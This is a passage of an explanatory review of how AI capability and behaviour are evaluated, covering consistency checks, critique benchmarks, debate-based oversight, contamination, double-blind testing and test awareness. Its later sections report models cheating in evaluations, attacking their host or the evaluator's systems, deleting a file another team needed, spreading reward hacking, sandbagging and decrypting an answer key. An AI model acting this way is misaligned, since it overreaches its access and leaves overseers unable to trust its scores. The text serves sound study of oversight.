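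Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit across 14 related questions. The average ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from August 2025, so the most consistent model in the group was far from the most capable. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, which shows that a model can repeat its answers exactly and still contradict itself across related questions. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about a phone battery at 70%, made its forecasts less consistent. When it saw all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared.

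Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on harder questions, where they had to work out something unstated first. In one, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. From one paper's record, the chance that it is a careful source is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

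0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were significantly less consistent. All seven models passed simple checks almost every time, including the rule about opposites that GPT-3.5-turbo and o1-mini had often broken.

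Every question had a known answer, so Potash could also measure accuracy. Within each model, strongly inconsistent answers were on average two to five times as far from the truth as consistent ones. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when nobody knows the answer. Part of the link is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

The best model's results also show that consistent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were about four times as far from the truth as from each other, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Its average error was equivalent to saying 58% when the right answer is 50%. Some of that error comes from questions that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, because a model can reasonably interpret those words in different ways.

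### Why passing proves so little

If a system's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, however capable the system is and however little the evaluator knows about the subject. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself.

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule relating the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy a chosen rule, and it became more consistent on that rule without reliably becoming more accurate. Consistency is better evidence when the model wasn't trained for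 it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model only to predict outcomes also reduced its contradictions.

The same asymmetry applies when evaluators compare several models. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement to detect unreliable AI graders. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 12. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least one grader made six or more mistakes and is at most 94% accurate. This method never raises a false alarm, but *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges that logic alone can't show that graders who agree are wrong.

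Agreement is still some evidence of being right. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement with logical rules to estimate the accuracy of simpler programs to within a few percentage points. Agreement is stronger evidence when the systems make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

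Adding more models may therefore not help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 models' answers didn't reduce their bias at all. If the biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced them almost fourfold.

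Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels wherever possible to test the assumptions. For scans, evaluators could use biopsies or a year of follow-up for a random sample of patients, including those on whom the doctors and the program agree. If the doctors and the program make the same mistake on 10% of scans, a random sample of 29 scans has a 95% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. If they do so on only 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 scans for the same chance.

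## Letting AI critics search for errors that humans can check

No test can show whether a 50-page argument that nobody can follow is correct, the way a biopsy can show whether a scan reveals cancer. But someone who can't check the whole argument may still be able to check one alleged mistake in it. Suppose page 31 relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader might accept it. If a critic suggests trying n = 40, the reader can confirm the mistake by calculating the result, 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

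Evidence like this is called a witness. It shows that an answer contains an error, and a person can check it without understanding the rest of the answer. Other examples are a failing test case for a program and two passages that contradict each other. AI models can do the difficult search for mistakes, while people check the short, specific claims of error that result.

### A benchmark without an answer key

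Marro and colleagues, who doubted that formal verification could fully solve the problem of checking answers, built a benchmark around witnesses and presented it at a machine learning conference in 2026. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, models write the questions, answer them and look for one another's mistakes:

1. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for faults in both. If the judges uphold even one complaint, the organisers discard the question, so a model can't win by asking something unanswerable.
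3. Another model, the answerer, attempts the question. If it gives up, the benchmarker wins.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, which gives the answerer the win, or submits a critique with a witness.
5. The two models can argue about the critique for up to five turns each.
6. The remaining models vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and otherwise a person reads the alleged error, the witness and the debate, and decides.

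A critique can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check. Allowing the last kind of critique stops an answerer from winning by being vague.

In the primes example, the answerer would lose once the judges confirmed that 1,681 is 41 × 41, provided the argument depends on the false claim. If the claim appeared only in an aside, the judges should reject the critique.

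### Turning wins into scores

Nobody rates the questions for difficulty, so the team estimates difficulty and ability together from the results. The formula is closely related to the one behind Elo ratings:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − θ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here β is the answerer's strength and θ = α + δ is the question's difficulty, where α is the typical difficulty of the benchmarker's questions and δ is how much this question's difficulty differs from α.

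If a benchmarker with an α of 0.5 writes an unusually hard question, with a δ of 0.7, the difficulty is 1.2. An answerer with a β of 2 has a 69% chance of winning, since σ(0.8) is 0.69, while one with a β of −1 has a 10% chance. The gap between the two is equivalent to about 520 Elo points.

To fit the model, the team looks for the values of β, α and δ that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, with a penalty on extreme values. If the weaker answerer wins, the fit tends to raise that answerer's β and lower the question's estimated difficulty.

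The value of α reflects both how hard a model's questions are and how well it catches errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately but decided the results couldn't support it. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake, and these two explanations would move the scores in opposite directions.

### The eight-model experiment

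Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models attempted each question, producing 2,464 answers. People with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours ruling on disputes. They could use language models to help them understand a problem, so their verdicts were not purely human.

DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the strongest answerers. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi 4 and GPT-4o came next, and GPT-3.5 was last. Scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the results on questions left out of the fit, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result.

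The ranking also agreed with the models' results on three mathematics contests written by people, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. But the eight models fall into three groups of four, three and one. If the models fall into the same groups in a contest's results, a ranking that puts the groups in the correct order but orders the models within them at random will have an average correlation of 0.83 with those results. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-5.2, but it provides little evidence that the method can rank the leading models, as a benchmark for very capable systems must.

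No person answered the questions, so the experiment also can't show whether any model is better than people. A mathematician could join as a ninth answerer and get a β on the same scale, but would have to answer dozens of research-style questions for the estimate to be useful.

### What surviving criticism proves

A valid witness proves that an answer contains an error, no matter who found the witness. The answer's conclusion may still be true, because a proof with a false step can end in a correct theorem.

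An answer that survives has been tested only by these critics and judges, within these budgets. How much confidence it deserves depends on the share of errors the critics catch. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong. If the critics expose 90% of the wrong answers, about 4% of the surviving answers are wrong, compared with about 23% if they expose only 30%.

Marro and colleagues measured the critics' accuracy by treating GPT-5.4's judgments as correct. GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of the critiques, depending on the model that wrote them, although the models' own accuracy on the questions ranged from 16% to 99%. This suggests that weak models can find errors they would have made themselves, unless GPT-5.4 makes the same mistakes as the critics.

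The team also looked for contradictions between answers that nobody had proved wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that in 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question (4.2%), the two answers couldn't both be right. The rate was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the leading models. Marro and colleagues conclude that their method probably misses fewer errors as models improve. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, and neither this test nor the critics would catch a shared mistake.

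The method works only where a short piece of evidence is usually enough to prove a wrong answer wrong. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective questions and some claims that something exists when nobody has constructed an example of it. An omission in a research report is a borderline case, because readers can check it once a critic names an overlooked paper that contradicts the conclusion.

### Can weaker judges reach the right verdict?

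Evaluators can't yet test judges on systems whose errors nobody can identify, so they usually handicap the judge. In a common design, two debaters who have read a long story argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the story picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

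*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), an early study with human debaters, found that people were no more accurate after reading written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. Longer debates, also between people, worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

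In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the source story, so the judges had short pieces of evidence they could rely on.

Hiding the story makes the judge less informed but no less intelligent, so these gains may come mainly from the debaters passing on information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate had mixed results, compared with letting the judge answer alone, on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information but was a weaker model than the debaters.

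The critique benchmark is a newer test of weak judges. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with single models, even GPT-3.5 ranked the eight models almost the same way, with a correlation of at least 0.98. This is encouraging, but a ranking can stay the same despite many wrong verdicts if the errors hurt all the models about equally.

Critics can also help people directly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code. Graders preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers who worked with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

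Training a model to satisfy human judges can make its errors harder for them to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded models for answers that people approved of. The models hardly got better at the tasks, but the rate at which people with limited time accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about stories and 18 for programming problems. Debate might counter this because an opponent tries to expose the misleading answer, but the opponent has to be good enough to find the flaw.

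Two results from 2025 suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the setting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims about ten points more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI. The gain was smaller for people who began with sceptical views. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model led by 400 Elo points in general ability, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in debate but only 9–14% in the other three games, which included finding a backdoor hidden in code.

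### Research proposals, where no short witness exists

Two scientists who disagree about whether an experiment is worth six months cannot settle the matter by pointing to a single line. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgements about AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

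The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and a model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. For a human baseline, the team compared the scores of researchers who hadn't been part of the same discussion. These researchers preferred the same proposal 77% of the time.

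Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, and the weakest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are independent, but they reuse 50 proposals, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is not clearly worse than the researchers' score.

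Newer models have not done better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two other recent models scored near chance. Only a score below about 40% would make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

The 77% measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. If one proposal in each pair is better, and the labels and the other researchers identify it independently and equally often, each must be right about 87% of the time to agree on 77% of pairs. A perfect judge would then score only about 87%. Like Manheim's cancer-detecting program, a model would lose points whenever it was right and the researchers' labels were wrong.

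Before the filtering, the researchers' agreement across all their original preferences was 53%, close to chance, and after discussion it was 49%. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the discussions, some disagreements turned out to come from misreading a proposal, which a colleague can correct by pointing to the text. Others were about how well a technique would work, which nobody could settle without trying it.

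*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results to judge models on eight open-ended research tasks in AI development. A model chooses experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any of the experts who tried it, from a group of 24. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with 2.3 times less computing for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

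TASTE and TasteVal give opposite results on whether models have better research judgement than people, but they test different parts of it. TasteVal supplies the research problem and measures how efficiently a model works on it, whereas TASTE tests judgement about which projects are worth starting. TasteVal also averaged only three experts per task, so there may well be better researchers than those it recruited. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but suspects that its score may involve some leakage and that the benchmark mostly measures experimental design.

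### Why a weak judge can be enough

Theory explains why disputes about individual steps are much easier to judge than whole arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) studies debates about the result of a long computation.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents a calculation with a million steps and a wrong result. If the starting point is right, there must be a first wrong step. An honest opponent does the calculation once and names that step, and the judge checks only that one. A dishonest critic who attacks a correct calculation has to name a correct step, so the judge rejects the complaint.

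The debate is "doubly efficient" because the judge does far less work than solving the problem would take, and the honest debater does only about as much work as the original calculation, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. In earlier theory, the honest debater's work could grow exponentially. Marro and colleagues cite this result as a formal basis for their benchmark because it shows that a limited judge can settle disputes about problems the judge couldn't solve. Some steps can also be human judgements, such as whether a summary is fair, and people have to make only a few of them.

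The theorem assumes that the argument breaks down into explicit steps and that the honest debater can carry them out. Real arguments often leave steps out. A dishonest debater might also construct an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if both know there must be one. The same three researchers proposed a protocol for that problem in 2025, but it needs further assumptions about the argument. The theorem also doesn't cover a pair of TASTE proposals unless somebody can first turn "this project is more promising" into a series of steps that a judge can check.

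### A question that a trusted system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
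- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts an argument by the logician Kurt Gödel. Let A be an AI system that examines computer programs and answers "stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". In the simplest version, A always replies and gives the same reply whenever it examines the same program. We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "stops", G runs forever; otherwise, G stops immediately.

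If A answered "stops", it would be wrong. An accurate system can therefore never give that answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can reach this conclusion by the same reasoning, but A can't give the correct answer without making it false.

In this simple version, a sceptic could run G and watch it stop. The general proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes never reply. The program in that proof has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. The person's proof that the program always stops depends on the assumption that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding paths through networks, and prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

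A second AI system could answer the question about A, just as a person can, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an ability that machines lack. If G asked a mathematician instead of A and did the opposite of what she predicted, she couldn't correctly answer "stops" either. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's work that people do have such an ability, but Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from this much-disputed argument.

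The theorem also allows a system to be superhuman in the sense of doing better than a specified group of people on a specified task. A system could solve millions of problems that no person can solve and still fail on G, which someone built to defeat it. But an evaluator who assumes that a system never gives a wrong answer can't also claim that it matches people on every problem.

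## Tests of the evaluations themselves

A test score can be higher or lower than the ability it is supposed to measure. Errors in the answer key are one reason, but a score also depends on what the system saw before the test, what it did during the test, and how hard the evaluator tried to bring out its best performance. Researchers have measured some of these effects by testing the evaluations as well as the models.

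### Leaked questions

Contamination raises a score because a model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. If a model can solve a share a of the questions unaided, and has memorised the answers to a random share c of them, its score is

a + c(1 − a)

A model that can solve 60% of the questions would score 70% if it had memorised a quarter of the answers.

Evaluators can check whether a model has benefited from seeing test questions in training by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

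*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites 2026 research showing that leaked data raises scores more when there is more of it and when the model is larger. This complicates claims of superhuman performance, which people usually make about the largest models.

Keeping questions private prevents most leaks, but an evaluator who tests a company's model through its online service sends the company every question. Contracts can forbid the company to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody keeps them by mistake. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and risk losing its most valuable secret.

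### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the test to an exam that no student can see in advance. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused prompts from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

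The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected environment whose contents even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The procedure Trask and colleagues describe works roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service, and both sides check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to use.
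2. Each side uploads its secret material and its code. It can black out parts of the code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
3. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

The evaluators still had to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software nobody else can inspect. Normally a cloud provider would need the manufacturer's help to look inside an enclave, so a customer is safe as long as the two don't collude. Here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the system software to check its fingerprint. Some of Gemini's code was also proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to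 inspect all of it.

The pilot therefore protects the prompts much better against accidental leaks than against deliberate misconduct by Google. Accidental leaks may well be the more common problem, and running the enclave on another company's cloud would remove some of the remaining doubt. An evaluator who can't see the weights also can't directly confirm that they belong to the model the public uses. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing, which they put at under 5%.

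### Cheating during the test

An enclave can keep the questions secret until the test starts, but an agent can still break the rules during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models must find a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for the solution or attacked the machine they were running on. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

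AISI used a language model to flag cheating in the record of each run. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates for five models in 475 runs per model, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. In that case, the gap between those two models is probably real, but the gaps between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

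Asking the models is not a reliable check for cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff also read the records, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated a published AISI result, though they can't rule out one that both they and the monitor missed.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a result. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 12-hour tasks, solves six honestly, fails six, and passes eight by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if they are discarded. Its 50% time horizon could therefore be below, above, or exactly 12 hours, depending on how the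 evaluator treats the cheats.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, produced the 11-hour estimate for Sol mentioned earlier. Counting cheating as success produced the estimate above 270 hours, and R&D World reports that discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the interval is so wide because discarding those attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11-hour figure could be too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

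In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, except those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

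| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates don't measure how much of any benchmark score is false. Deleting a colleague's file is bad behaviour, but it wouldn't raise a model's score on a physics exam with unpublished answers.

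*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that a third of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An evaluator who tests a team of agents should therefore check every agent's work, because accepting one cheat can lead the other agents to cheat.

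### Reporting only the best result

A developer can get an inflated score without cheating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If 27 versions are equally good, luck alone will put the highest score about two standard errors above their true ability. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading AI company privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the top scorer. That version may have been better than the others, but its score probably included some luck. Testing it again on new questions would show how much. Outsiders can't correct for the selection without knowing how many versions the developer tried, just as they can't interpret ten solved open problems without knowing how many attempts failed.

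A system can fairly make several attempts at a question if it has to decide which answer to submit, because choosing well is part of the task. But if an evaluator counts the question as solved whenever any attempt matches the answer key, the system gets credit for choosing the right answer when the evaluator chose it.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. It has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

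The team tested 18 models, and these are the results for the best five:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success on a single attempt (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Families passed on the best of four attempts (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Families passed when every attempt at every variant must succeed (family pass^4) | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Scores on the strictest measure, which requires a model to succeed on all k attempts, are lower partly because of arithmetic. If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds on each with probability p, it succeeds on all k with probability p^k. With p at 0.96 and k at 4, this is about 85%.

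Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 attempts per family. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed in only 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. Mistakes about pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists misjudged positions and directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) as common errors. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

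The exam overstates how often models fail simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. People make careless mistakes too. Someone who gets each prompt right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 85% of the families, about as many as the leading models. To show that people are more reliable, an evaluator has to score them on the same strict measure.

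### Can a system that fails easy tasks be superhuman?

Under the definition used so far, a system can be superhuman at one task and fail at others that people find easy, because superhuman performance is claimed for a particular task. AlphaFold can't count coffee mugs, but that isn't evidence against the protein structures it predicts. Similarly, misreading a neon sign doesn't change the result of an AI system that outscored every student at the programming olympiad.

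The argument against calling a model's reasoning superhuman when it fails easy problems is that people use the term to mean an ability that carries over from one problem to the next. We expect someone who can do graduate physics to count mugs correctly. If a model can do the physics but can't count the mugs, its physics score may reflect something narrower than reasoning. Unreliability on easy steps also matters in long tasks. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 17-step task only about half the time.

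These failures undermine the broader claim, much as KataGo's blind spot undermines the claim that it beats people in every kind of position. They count against a narrower claim only if the job includes the easy task. Miscounting objects hardly matters in a system that proves theorems, but it would disqualify one that counts tumours on a scan.

### Scores that are too low

A model's score can also understate its capability if the evaluator used a poor prompt, withheld useful tools or stopped the model too early. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Current models usually reason step by step without being asked, so adding this sentence matters much less now.

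A model's score also depends on its computing budget. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. A test with too small a budget can therefore understate a model's ability. Evaluators can check for this by raising the budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability.

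Safety filters can lower a score too, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. AISI runs some of its cybersecurity tests with the developers' filters switched off and gives the models internet access, as a human attacker would have. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that results from these tests don't describe the models as the public uses them. Internet access also makes cheating easier, so a test designed to avoid underestimating a model may inflate its score.

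A model might also deliberately underperform. To look for this, evaluators can check whether its score jumps when they change the instructions or train it a little more.

Weak elicitation is a fairly safe mistake when the aim is to show that a system beats people, since a system that wins with a poor set-up would probably win by more with a better one. But it is dangerous for AISI, which needs to know what a determined attacker could do with a model.

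### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. The models are now well over a year old, so newer ones may be better at this. A model that can spot a test when asked may still not notice one unprompted.

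Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.6, without being asked to, identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers on two BrowseComp questions. The model had failed to find the answers by ordinary searching and began to suspect that it was being tested. It then worked out which test it was and found the encrypted answers online. Two questions out of 1,266 barely affect the score, but the case shows that encrypting an answer key doesn't protect it from a capable agent if the means of decrypting it are public.

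A measurement of ability is usually still accurate when the model recognises the test, just as an exam can measure students who know they are sitting one. Recognition is a bigger problem for measurements of behaviour. If a model cheats less when it suspects a test, its cheating rate in Gray Swan's scenarios would understate its rate in ordinary work. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, or compare the results with records of real use, where there is no test to recognise.

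### What benchmarks can still establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

His answer is that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When Recht and colleagues built a new version in 2019, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same, so someone using the old test to choose the better of two models would usually have chosen correctly.

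Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because developers prepare their models for different tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues proposed giving every model the same practice material before the test. When they did this with 61 models, the rankings from 24 benchmarks agreed much more closely. But the method requires training each model, which outsiders often can't do with the leading commercial ones.

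Hardt's argument supports comparisons between models better than comparisons between models and people. If leaked questions add ten points to every model's score, the models stay in the right order, but each score rises ten points relative to the human baseline.
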